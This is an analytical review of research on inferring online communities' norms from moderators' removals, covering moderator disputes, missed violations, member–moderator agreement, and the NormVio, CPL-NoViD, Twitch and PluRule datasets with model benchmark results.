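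ChatGPT had no training on the removals, and giving it the written rules did not improve its average score. Kim and colleagues suggest that it already recognised common violations such as hate speech, and that the rules do not reveal the more specific criteria. Their test does not isolate the effect of the rules, though, because the prompt without them asked whether moderators would delete the comment, while the prompt with them asked whether the rules prohibited it. The rules also came from Reddit's current data service, so their wording may be years newer than the comments. The rules did raise ChatGPT's F1 score in r/fantasyfootball from 0.32 to 0.48, but a BERT model trained on past removals reached 0.82.

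A high score for a phrase can still be misleading. "Mod", short for moderator, had an average score of 0.68 and exceeded 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of 60 subreddit classifiers flagged all 50. These classifiers treated mentioning moderators as a violation, although the macro norm is against abusing them.

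The researchers then checked real comments and found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of those containing "mod". They take this to support the hypothesis that many communities have little tolerance for discussion of moderators, whether critical or not. But removed comments make up half of their dataset, while by their own estimate moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. If the 90% comes from that balanced dataset, as it appears to, adjusting for the 5% rate lowers the odds of removal from 9 to 1 to 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1, which is a removal rate of roughly 32%. Even in a subreddit at the 90% mark, moderators would leave up about two thirds of the comments that mention them, so a classifier that flagged all such comments would be wrong more often than right.

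## How well removals represent a community's norms

A classifier trained on removals counts as accurate when it matches what moderators did, so it can only be as good a guide to a community's norms as the removals are. A removal can misrepresent a norm if a second moderator would have restored the comment, if moderators left up many similar comments, or if members disagree with the moderators about what the rule requires.

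### When moderators overrule each other

Moderation logs list every action on a comment, so they show whether moderators disagreed about it, while an archive of removed comments shows only the outcome. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected five years of logs from 24 subreddits that publish them voluntarily. They left out logs from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderate. The logs contain 4,272,178 approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments. Bots took 44% of these actions.

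The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment. For example, AutoModerator might remove a comment for a forbidden word, one human moderator might restore it, and another might remove it again. They treat the last action as the correct answer because it lasted.

Disputed cases account for 13.54% of all actions, which the paper describes as one in seven cases. The share of comments is probably lower, because a dispute takes at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can therefore involve at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the total.

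In most disputes, a human reversed a bot's removal. A bot acted first and a human acted last in 87% of the disputed sequences, and in 93% of those, a human approval came directly after the bot's removal. The paper also reports that 54% of disputes involved only humans, which can't be true of the same set of cases, and it does not explain the difference. Alipour and colleagues read some of the reversed bot removals and found that word filters had often caused them. In r/KotakuInAction, a subreddit about video games, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

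A human moderator corrected that mistake, but moderators don't always do so. Some political subreddits filter the word "idiot", and in one of them AutoModerator removed a comment that began "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot". Human moderators rarely reversed removals of this kind. They may have agreed with the removals or never reviewed them. A model trained on those removals would learn a norm against calling oneself an idiot, which the moderators may never have intended.

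In Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data, a removed comment that a human restored within a day looks the same as one that was never removed, but one restored later still counts as a removal.

Disputes between humans are less common but more informative about norms. Alipour and colleagues found 11,587 cases in which two human moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. On average, the moderator who reversed the first action had served 51 days longer than the other. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it may equally show that newer moderators are reluctant to overrule senior ones. The gap is also small, given that some of these moderators had joined as early as 2012.

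Moderators may disagree about a case even if nobody disputed it. Most comments drew only one action (there were 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments), so there was usually no second opinion. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked four of the 19 moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit, to judge 134 past comments, with two moderators judging each one. The two disagreed on 14% of the comments (the paper gives 16% elsewhere), and the moderators' judgments differed from the original decision 26% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and the researchers chose the comments to cover many kinds of case, but they suggest that a different moderator on duty would have removed a noticeably different set of comments.

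### Removals without a reason

Some removals have little to do with the comment itself. Almost 40% of the comments in Alipour and colleagues' logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. Moderators may clear a thread because the original post broke a rule or because the discussion was becoming hard to control, which also removes harmless comments. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded replies to removed comments for a similar reason, but that would not exclude comments made directly under a post if moderators cleared the entire thread.

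Moderators and bots can record a reason in the logs, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, about 16%, had one that the researchers could interpret. The recorded reason often predicted whether a dispute would follow. Formatting accounted for about 11% of undisputed cases, and disputes about it were rare, since anyone can check whether a comment is too short. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another as a group to disrupt or sway its discussions, was also more common in disputed cases. Moderators have to guess at a person's intentions in such cases, and sensible people may guess differently.

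These subreddits chose to publish their logs, and many are political or controversial, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Disputes may be rarer in a subreddit about gardening, and more common in subreddits whose moderators keep their logs private.

### Predicting disputed decisions

Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how cases ended. They drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers ending in removal and approval. They gave six models the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove the comment.

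The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "remove" and "approve". This prevents a model from doing well by always giving the same answer. On a balanced test, removing everything would score only 0.33, while tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
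| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51, about chance, on disputes between humans. Disputes involving a bot were nearly as easy to predict as undisputed human decisions, probably because many of them began with an obvious mistake by a word filter. But 0.61 is also a poor score, and the models had trouble predicting these moderators even when nobody disagreed.

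The researchers argue that disputes between humans are inherently harder to judge, so that better models may not help much. They base this on a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI). For a comment *x* and final decision *y*,

PVI = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a trained model gives to the correct decision after reading the comment, and *p*(*y*) is the probability it would have without reading it. If the model starts at 50% and the text raises this to 90%, the PVI is about 0.85. If the text misleads the model, the PVI is negative. One removed comment read "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.89, which means that the model, starting from even odds, gave removal a chance of only about 7%.

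Disputes between humans had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions at almost every level of difficulty. This shows that the text of the comment was less useful to the model for predicting the outcome. It does not show that the cases are inherently hard, because PVI depends on the model and the input it is given. Here the model was RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, and its input was only the comment. A moderator who suspects trolling can read the thread and look up the person's earlier posts. None of the six language models had that information either, and none was its developer's most powerful model. The experiment did not test how well a strong model would do with the evidence that moderators have.

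Alipour and colleagues recommend sending ambiguous cases to several moderators instead of automating them, an approach they associate with *Venire* (2024), a panel review system guided by machine learning. For norm learning, a panel's votes would also make better data than a single removal. If three of five moderators would remove a comment, a dataset could record that split, and a model would not have to learn that the comment is simply unacceptable.

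### Violations that stay up

Classifiers also learn from comments that stayed up, and some of these break norms even though researchers normally treat them as examples of acceptable conduct. Park and colleagues estimated that 6.25% of the comments left up on popular subreddits in 2016–17 broke at least one of the eight macro norms, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4% to 7.1%. In December 2020 the figure was 4.28%, with an interval of 2.5% to 6.3%.

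They reached these estimates by combining classifiers with human checking. In one sample from r/videos, classifiers flagged a quarter of the comments and about a fifth of those were violations, as were about 1% of the unflagged comments. That gives

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575

or 5.75%, close to their final estimate of 5.95% for the subreddit. Repeating this with many random samples from 97 subreddits produced the overall figures and the confidence intervals.

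Park and colleagues also estimated that moderators removed 4.86% of all violations in the earlier period and 10.54% in the later one. For every 10,000 comments left up, these estimates work out as follows.

| | 2016–17 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments left up | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations among them | 625 | 428 |
| Further violations that moderators removed | 32 | 50 |
| Share of all violations removed | 4.9% | 10.5% |

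A perfect detector of macro norm violations would flag all 657 violations in the 2016–17 column, but researchers who scored it against moderators' actions would count 625 of those flags as errors. A model that has learned the norm can therefore score much worse than one that has learned which violations moderators happen to notice.

Balanced training sets hide this problem. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 removed comments and 1,000 that stayed up. At the 2016–17 rate, about 60 of those that stayed up break a macro norm. Park and colleagues' totals imply that about 0.8 million of the 2.8 million removed comments broke one, or roughly 290 in every 1,000. The training set then contains about 350 violations, and moderators appear to have removed more than four in five of them, although they removed only one in twenty on Reddit itself. A classifier trained on this set will correctly learn that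 violations are more likely than other comments to be removed, but it will greatly overestimate how often this happens.

Moderators are also much more likely to remove some kinds of violation than others. In 2016–17 they removed about 35% of comments that linked to pornography and 26% of those that abused or criticised moderators, but only 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Park and colleagues suggest that links are easier for AutoModerator to catch. A model that used removal rates to measure how seriously a community regards an offence would rate abusing or criticising a moderator as about six times as serious as using a misogynistic or vulgar slur.

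It's difficult to tell how many of the surviving violations moderators missed and how many they tolerated. Subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations left up, as one would expect if overworked moderators were missing them. But subreddits that care more about civility may also recruit more moderators. The rate of surviving violations ranged from 0.9% in r/AskHistorians to 14.5% in r/politics, and some of that variation must reflect what each community allows. Still, leaving out political and adult subreddits only reduced the overall rate from 6.25% to 5.26%.

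Members did not strongly reject these comments either. In the 2016–17 sample, violations that stayed up had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 7.3, compared with 10.3 for all comments, and they received about as many replies. A few very popular violations could raise the average even if most were unpopular, so this is weak evidence of approval.

Paid annotators from outside the subreddits decided what counted as a violation, and they read each comment without the conversation around it. They could have mistaken friendly teasing for a personal attack, and they would have missed comments that are offensive only in context. The study also did not count breaches of purely local norms. Because of these omissions, Park and colleagues think the true number of violations is probably higher than their estimate in many communities.

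One remedy, which Samory used, is to draw the acceptable examples from comments that a moderator has reviewed and approved. An approval at least shows that a moderator looked at the comment. But moderators mostly review comments that a user or a filter has flagged, so approvals provide little information about ordinary conversation.

### Whether moderators speak for members

Even if moderators agreed with one another and caught every violation, their decisions might not reflect what members think. Koshy and colleagues tested this on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion that they are willing to reconsider and others try to argue them out of it. Someone whose view has changed can award the successful commenter a "delta", a point that appears beside their username. The subreddit has five rules for comments:

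1. Direct replies to a post must challenge some part of it or ask a clarifying question.
2. Do not be rude or hostile.
3. Do not accuse anyone of arguing in bad faith.
4. Award a delta if your view has changed, and not for any other reason.
5. Contribute something meaningful.

The researchers approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, and only r/ChangeMyView's agreed to everything the study required. Between July and October 2021 they collected about 441,000 comments, along with users' reports and moderators' decisions. The following spring they invited people who commented there to take a survey, and 798, about one in ten, completed it.

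Each participant read five comments that someone had reported for breaking a rule. They said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the actual moderators would do. Afterwards they tried to pick the subreddit's real rules from a list that included five rules from elsewhere. They then rated the real rules from 1 to 5 and went back to the comments to decide which rules applied.

Participants liked the rules, giving every rule an average rating of at least 4.1 except the one about bad faith, which got 3.5. But only 13% of participants identified the rules without a mistake. On average, they selected the real rules 82% of the time and the false ones 30% of the time.

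Participants were also poor at predicting how moderators applied the rules. For comments reported under Rule 1, they predicted removal 39% of the time, but moderators had removed 80%. Participants underestimated removals for every rule except Rule 4, where moderators usually give a warning first. They were slightly less inclined to remove comments themselves than they expected moderators to be.

A difference in rates could mean that moderators are stricter than members, even if both agree on which comments are worst. Koshy and colleagues therefore estimated the correlation between members' opinion of a comment and the moderators' decision about it. It ranged from 0.15 for Rule 1 to 0.45 for Rule 4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

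These correlations understate how closely removals follow members' opinion, because support for removal can take any value from 0 to 100% while a comment is either removed or not. If support were spread evenly across that range, and moderators removed each comment with a probability equal to its support, removals would match members' opinion exactly on average, but the correlation would be only about 0.58. By that standard, 0.45 is fairly high, but 0.15 is still very low.

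The comments were also unusually contentious, since the person who wrote each one thought it acceptable and at least one reader did not. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample, in which most comments would be harmless. The two members who judged each comment gave different answers 30% of the time, so no set of decisions could have matched every judgment.

The gap over Rule 1 may exist because participants had forgotten the rule or never read it. When they could see the rules, they judged that a rule applied to far more of the comments, at a rate closer to the moderators' actual removal rate. But their judgments about individual comments did not correlate significantly better with the moderators' decisions.

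Members have few opportunities to learn what moderators would remove. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so a member can read the moderators' explanation but not the comment it refers to. Participants' predictions of what moderators would do correlated with their own opinions at 0.89, which suggests that they mostly guessed that moderators agreed with them. Koshy and colleagues also cite a survey by Jhaver and others, in which 73% of Reddit users whose posts moderators had recently removed said they had not suspected that the posts would be removed.

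r/ChangeMyView is a single subreddit, and one whose moderators take more trouble than most to explain themselves. They publish detailed guidelines and give public reasons for most removals. The gap may be wider elsewhere. It may also be wider on r/ChangeMyView than the survey could show, since anyone who disliked the moderation enough to stop commenting would not have received a link.

### Whether moderators report norms or make them

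One could reply that moderators cannot be wrong about their community's norms in this way, because their decisions help to create those norms. If a football referee rules that a tackle was a foul, it counts as a foul for the rest of the match, whatever the crowd thinks. Alipour and colleagues similarly describe disputed cases as occasions for setting norms as well as errors to correct. On these occasions, a team of moderators identifies precedents and agrees on a standard.

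A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Koshy and colleagues that the team adopted Rule 3, which bans accusing other users of bad faith, because so many users did not think such accusations were inherently rude. The moderators therefore chose a norm that members did not already share.

On Bicchieri's account, the rule has become a norm only if enough members know it and expect one another to follow it. A moderator's decision can bring this about, but only if members find out about it, can tell what it requires of them, and accept that such questions are for moderators to settle. A removal without explanation does little to inform them, since hardly anyone sees the comment and nobody learns what was wrong with it. Of the real rules, participants were least likely to recognise Rule 3 and liked it least, so it has probably become a norm for only some of them.

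The argument from authority is strongest where a community needs some standard but any of several would work. For example, moderators can require a date in the title of each post, and if they enforce this openly, members will soon expect it of one another. The argument also holds when moderators interpret a vague rule the same way many times and explain each decision. It is much weaker when members already have a clear view of the matter, because moderators can then enforce a rule for years without persuading anyone.

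AutoModerator's removal of the comment containing "entrenched" did not reflect a community norm. Nobody had decided that the word was unacceptable, no member could have learned to avoid it, and a human moderator reversed the removal. The removal of a harmless comment when moderators clear a whole thread doesn't reflect a norm against that comment either. Both comments can enter a dataset with the same label as one that a team of moderators debated and agreed to remove.

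Removals under Rule 1 on r/ChangeMyView only partly represent the community's norms. Moderators removed 80% of the comments reported under the rule. Members strongly supported it, and applied the rules more strictly after reading them. So the removals are good evidence of what moderators enforce and some evidence of what members would accept if they thought about it, but poor evidence of what members expect when they write a comment. A model that predicted these removals perfectly would be useful to moderators, but if a newcomer asked it what other members would object to, its answer would often be too strict.

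## NormVio: detecting violations by type of rule

The NormVio dataset records which rule the moderator cited for each comment removal. Chan Young Park (not the Park cited in earlier sections) and six co-authors released it in 2021 with their paper, *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. It contains about 52,000 comments (the paper sometimes gives 51,000) from some 3,200 subreddits. Moderators had removed 20,137 of these comments and publicly explained each removal.

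### From a comment to a label

The NormVio team started with the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers in April 2021 and collected each moderator's latest 500 comments. They kept replies to removed comments if the replies gave a rule's number or repeated its exact text.

One of these replies came from r/classicwow, a subreddit about the classic version of the game World of Warcraft. A member had commented that some game was already dead to nearly everyone, ending with "get over it you stupid idiot". A moderator removed the comment and replied that it broke Rule 2, "Be civil and respectful". The team's search found the reply because it gave a rule number. They looked for the removed text in Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit, and retrieved the conversation that led up to it. The archive did not have the text for another 20,727 removals. For comparison, the team included as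 many as two conversations from the same post that were of similar length and where moderators had not intervened.

The team then labeled the comment based on the rule. They took Fiesler and colleagues' 24 types of rule and dropped three: two that describe how a rule is phrased and one so broad that it covers over 90% of rules. This left 21, which the paper also calls "over twenty types of norms". For each type, they trained a BERT-based classifier on the rules that Fiesler and colleagues had coded by hand. Finally, they merged the 21 types into nine categories. Rule 2 counted as a "personality" rule, which belongs to the incivility category, so the comment's label is "incivility".

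Classifiers labeled each comment by the type of rule the moderator cited. Nobody on the team judged whether the comment itself was uncivil. The classifiers' F1 scores averaged 75 out of 100, but were only 46 for rules on low-quality content and 43 for rules on personal armies.

The table shows what each category combines and its share of the rules and of the removed comments. The shares in each column add up to more than 100% because a rule can belong to several categories.

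| Category | Types of rule it combines | Share of rules | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | Personality | 14% | 51% |
| Harassment | Harassment, publishing private details | 6% | 14% |
| Spam | Spam, reposting, copyright | 26% | 12% |
| Format | Format, images, links | 26% | 7% |
| Content | Low quality, sexual or graphic material, spoilers | 18% | 7% |
| Off-topic | Off-topic, politics | 12% | 7% |
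| Hate speech | Hate speech | 3% | 4% |
| Trolling | Trolling, personal armies | 3% | 4% |
| Meta-rules | Voting, moderation, reddiquette | 5% | 3% |

Without merging, there would have been too little data to train on. The subreddits had 24,916 rules in total, so there was on average less than one recovered removal per rule, and fewer than ten per subreddit. This scarcity also weakens the paper's claim that most rules are not enforced. A rule may have no examples in NormVio because moderators enforce it without citing it.

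### Hate speech and the rest

*Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* attributes only 4% of the removals to rules against hate speech, the main focus of research on harmful language. Hate speech and general incivility together account for just 55%. To see what existing systems would miss, the researchers used 5,131 comments, including 2,014 violations. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, missed 42% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 20% of the other comments. A model trained only on NormVio's incivility and hate speech cases missed 34% of the violations.

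A system that learns only to detect toxicity will miss much of what moderators enforce. In one example from the dataset, moderators of r/Windows10 removed the comment "Linux rules :)" as trolling, though it would be harmless in most other communities. Better recognition of abusive words would not help a system catch this violation, because the comment contains none.

Most of the removals still concern how people treat one another, since incivility, harassment, trolling and hate speech together make up as much as 73% of them. The shares also describe only comments whose removal a moderator explained. In a pilot check, the mix of violations was nearly the same whether the moderator's reply named a rule or the researchers had to infer it. But the check did not cover removals without any reply, such as spam that a filter deletes silently.

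Harassment, incivility and trolling tended to come later in a conversation than spam and format violations. The researchers suggest that harassers and trolls express themselves less openly to delay moderation. A simpler explanation is that quarrels take a few replies to develop.

### What the models read

The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category. BERT converts each comment into numbers. When the input includes the earlier conversation, a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence item by item) combines the comments in order. The researchers compared four inputs: the comment alone, the comment with the conversation before it, the comment with the subreddit's name, and all three together.

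The subreddit's name helped most, improving scores significantly in every category and by 8 points for incivility. The best model averaged 78.6, which the paper describes as a nearly 50% improvement over systems that ignore context. That percentage is relative, and systems such as Perspective were never trained on these rules.

The largest improvement was in harassment. The classifier found 39 of the 205 harassment cases in the test set from the comment alone, and 144 when it was also given the subreddit's name. False alarms fell from 171 to 43. The model that read only the comment had, reasonably, labelled the r/classicwow comment harassment, but the dataset's label was incivility. None of r/classicwow's eight rules fell into the harassment category, so its moderators cited the civility rule for harassment too. Of the 154 false alarms that the name corrected, 106 were also incivility cases.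 Much of what the model learned about these subreddits was therefore which rule their moderators cite for abuse, not how much abuse they tolerate.

Including the earlier conversation helped the classifier most with format violations, where it found 65 of 190 cases instead of 45, with fewer false alarms. In one example, someone asked where to buy a product and then replied to their own question with a link. On its own, the link could have been a format violation, but the question made it clear that the moderators had removed it as spam. The conversation made little difference for incivility and harassment.

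A second kind of model reads the text of a rule along with the comment and decides whether the comment breaks it. For training, the researchers paired each removed comment with the rule it broke and with a randomly chosen wrong rule from the same subreddit. For testing, they paired each comment with every rule in its subreddit. Adding the conversation and the subreddit's name helped this model less than it helped the first kind, perhaps because the rule already resolved some of the ambiguity. The two kinds of model were tested differently, so their scores are not comparable.

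### Putting the rule into a prompt

*CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2023) replaced the recurrent network with a prompt containing the subreddit's name, one rule, up to six comments in order, and the question "Does the last comment violate the subreddit rule?" T5, a language model from before the chatbot era, fills in "Yes" or "No". T5 had already learned to process connected text during pretraining, so it did not need a separate network to combine the comments.

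They also re-ran the older BERT design on NormVio. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs. Its first column shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Category | Commonest answer | BERT design | CPL-NoViD, last comment only | CPL-NoViD, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 76.5 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| Harassment | 57.7 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
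| Spam | 77.8 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Format | 62.8 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| Content | 66.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Off-topic | 59.4 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| Hate speech | 54.4 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| Trolling | 55.7 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Meta-rules | 52.8 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Average | 62.6 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 |

The first column puts the others in perspective. CPL-NoViD beats the constant answer by 24 points on hate speech but by only 4 on incivility, the category that accounts for half of all removals. (These scores are not comparable with those in the original paper. Under the macro-F1 measure used there, a constant answer can't exceed 50.)

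Conversational context helped most in detecting off-topic comments, trolling and violations of meta-rules, and did not help with incivility or harassment. It did not help with format violations either, although it had in the original experiments. The likely reason is that CPL-NoViD is always given the rule, so it needs the conversation less to identify the type of violation.

The prompt contributed little on average. When He and colleagues put T5 into the older design, it scored 77.8, and the remaining 0.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The prompt seemed to help where data were scarce, as with trolling. But with 50 training examples per category, CPL-NoViD scored 59.9, worse than always giving the same answer. Models of this generation needed many examples, and merging rules was a way to provide them.

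### Live chat on Twitch

The context that matters also depends on how people talk on a platform. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies Twitch, where viewers comment on a live video in a single chat. The channels in the data averaged about 316 messages a minute, and 70% of messages had fewer than four words. The chat has no threads to show who is replying to whom.

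The researchers collected 4,583 Twitch messages that had led moderators to act against a user. They left out cases where the action came within a second, since a bot was probably responsible. They sorted 329 rules from popular channels into 15 types and then 8 categories. Unlike with NormVio, they did not have the moderators' reasons, so three regular viewers of live streams inferred which rule each message had broken. The viewers did this in three stages, seeing first the message alone, then up to two minutes of preceding chat, and finally the video.

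When viewers saw only the message, they could not identify a violation in 33% of cases. Adding the chat reduced this to 8.5%, and adding the video as well reduced it only slightly further, to 7.5%. Some violations were very hard to spot without the chat. Once viewers could see it, mentions of other streamers, which some channels forbid, rose from 0.7% of cases to 10.6%, whereas discrimination stayed at just over 2%. In 6.6% of cases viewers also needed background knowledge, for example that a particular streamer had banned the emoji "PogU".

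Context also helped models tell moderated messages from others. The F1 score rose from 70 with the message alone to 91 with the five messages before it, and to 95 with the first five messages of the two-minute window. Moon and colleagues infer that the real offence often came well before the moderator acted. But it is odd that the earlier chat was more informative than the messages just before, and the model may partly have learned to recognise a heated chat or a particular channel. Context did not consistently help it identify the kind of violation. The score for harassment rose from 52 to 61, while the score for discrimination fell from 11 to 5.

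Although the two platforms have categories with similar names, a model trained on harassment in NormVio scored only 26 on Twitch, compared with 62 for a model trained on Twitch data.

### One "be civil" or many

Merging rules into categories gave the NormVio team enough examples to train on and let them study much more than hate speech. It also gave each removal a rough reason. But it treats "be civil" as the same norm wherever it appears. r/RoastMe's rule against abuse would probably fall into the same category as r/classicwow's Rule 2, or a similar one, even though r/RoastMe exists for insults that would break Rule 2.

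Kim and colleagues object that communities sharing a rule such as "be civil" apply different criteria, and that it is unclear whether one community's criteria hold in another. Their phrase scores support this. In one subreddit, phrases that address another user directly, such as "you must", predicted removal much less than the subreddit's treatment of other personal attacks would suggest. They also object that the method works only where moderators explain their decisions. NormVio found usable explanations in about 3% of the 100,000 subreddits it searched.

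The NormVio team could reply that their models do receive the subreddit's name, and so could learn a different standard of civility for each place. In principle that is right, but with fewer than ten removals per subreddit on average, most communities provide too little evidence of their own standard. The comparison comments don't help much either. The researchers chose them for the length of the conversation, not for rudeness, so few are likely to show how rude a comment can be before moderators object. (Some may also be violations that moderators missed.)

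Results from He and colleagues give some indication of where merging does most harm. They trained CPL-NoViD on eight categories and tested it on the ninth. Leaving out meta-rules lowered the score on them by about one point, but leaving out content rules lowered it from 72.2 to 62.4, below that of the constant answer. They point out that "low-quality" can mean very different things in different subreddits. When they instead left one subreddit at a time out of training, scores ranged from 65.7 on r/LabourUK to 82.6 on r/classicwow. Some of that range may come from differences in how hard the subreddits' cases are, since the experiment did not include a model trained on each subreddit's own data for comparison.

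The NormVio team's second kind of model reads the actual rule, so it does not need the categories. Later work, including *Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) and PluRule (Kachwala and colleagues), takes this further by giving the model a community's full list of rules and having it pick the one that best applies. This preserves the wording of each community's rules, but two subreddits can both have the rule "be civil" and enforce it differently.

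## PluRule: choosing the broken rule from a community's own list

In PluRule, Kachwala and colleagues give a model a comment, a description of its subreddit and the subreddit's full list of rules. The model must choose the rule the comment breaks or answer "No rules broken". The right answer is the rule a moderator cited at the time. The dataset contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules from 1,989 subreddits, in nine languages, and includes images from the original posts.

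### From a moderator's reply to a label

The researchers began with an extended copy of the Pushshift archive, which holds about 15 billion comments. Reddit flags comments that moderators write in their official role, so the researchers picked out about 10 million of these. They left out direct replies to posts because they wanted violations in comments. They also left out comments from accounts whose names suggested a bot. In November 2025 they downloaded each subreddit's rules, then excluded adult communities and any with fewer than two rules. About 9 million moderator comments and 131,400 rules remained.

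The NormVio team had searched such replies for a rule's number or exact text. Kachwala and colleagues matched comments to rules by meaning instead, because moderators renumber and reword their rules. They used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A moderator's comment matched a rule if the similarity of their lists was above 0.79, where 1 is the maximum. If two or more of the subreddit's rules scored above 0.75, the researchers discarded the comment as ambiguous.

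A moderator's comment "Please don't give away the ending" would count as a match if it scored 0.82 against "No spoilers" and 0.60 against the next closest rule. The researchers would not use a reply about an insult that scored 0.82 against "Be civil" and 0.77 against "No personal attacks", because the two scores are too close. About 672,000 moderator comments had a clear match.

The researchers also paired each violation with a compliant comment from the same discussion, at the same depth in the thread or one level higher, that had drawn no reply from a moderator. If several qualified, they preferred the one that shared the most preceding comments with the violation, then deeper comments and those with fewer votes. Because both comments come from the same discussion, a model can't succeed just by recognising a heated one. But favouring comments with fewer votes probably also raises the number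 of "compliant" comments that are really violations the moderators missed.

Most attempts to build a pair failed because someone had deleted or removed part of the discussion, and only 16,289 succeeded. Kachwala and colleagues think the surviving cases are milder than average, because moderators often remove serious offences without comment. A language model then read each moderator's comment and judged whether it stated a violation of the matched rule, only discussed the rule, or was unrelated to it. The researchers kept the 82% of cases where the model judged that the comment stated a violation.

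Finally, three of the researchers read 100 of the moderators' comments, all from English-language subreddits, and decided which rule each one cited. All three agreed on 85, and the automatic label was right every time. On 12 they split two to one, and the label matched the majority in 8. They could not agree on the other 3 until one of them looked again, and the label was right in all 3. The automatic label was therefore correct for 96% of the comments, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could be from about 90% to 98%.

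This check shows that the label nearly always matches the rule the moderator named, but not that the comment broke that rule. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, count 88 violations in PluRule's test set under rules about titles, although Reddit comments have no titles. Perhaps those moderators were answering comments about badly titled posts, in which case the dataset treats the wrong message as the violation.

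### A comment that breaks two rules

In December 2020, members of r/santamonica were arguing about a homeowners' lawsuit over the redevelopment of a hotel. One user pointed out that hotels bring in customers and tax revenue. Another replied "You must work for Dell", said that Dell had avoided taxes on the hotel for years, and called him "a right wing a-hole". A moderator cited Rule 6, which forbids calling people paid shills (secretly paid promoters) just because they disagree with you. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, chose Rule 2, "Respect other redditors", as the broken rule.

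GPT-5.2's answer is defensible, although its reasoning is poor. In its reasoning trace, the model classifies calling someone a "right wing a-hole" as a personal attack. But the insult is aimed at Dell, and Rule 2 protects users of the subreddit. A better argument for Rule 2 is that it is disrespectful to tell another user, without evidence, that he must be on somebody's payroll, in which case the same five words break both rules.

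Rule 6 is still the better answer. A community that has written a rule for a specific kind of accusation presumably wants moderators to use it. Citing that rule also gives the offender much more information than a general request for respect would, since someone new to r/santamonica might well think it acceptable to guess at an opponent's employer. But if the purpose is only to decide whether a comment should stay up, GPT-5.2 got this comment right.

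PluRule gives no credit for that. Answering "Respect other redditors" scores zero, just as "No spam" would. The filter for ambiguous cases doesn't help, because it discards moderators' replies that resemble two rules, not comments that break two rules. Kachwala and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5.2 recognised a violation but named a different rule. Mazzoni and Failla do report this for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that selects from a list of options instead of writing text. In six large subreddits, Jev flagged 60% of the violations but named the moderator's rule for only 37% of all violations. So in more than a third of the violations it caught, it named a different rule from the moderator's. Some of those answers were surely wrong, but others may have named another rule that the comment also broke, as in the r/santamonica example.

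### What 58% accuracy means

Kachwala and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and several sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that comes in an "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. The table shows results for input that included the whole discussion, the original post and labels for who wrote what, but no images. Accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, because half the comments are violations.

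| Model | Violations where it names the right rule | Compliant comments it recognises | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 43.3% | 72.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 42.1% | 72.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B Instruct | 32.4% | 72.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B Thinking | 41.0% | 57.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B Instruct | 30.7% | 67.1% | 48.9% |

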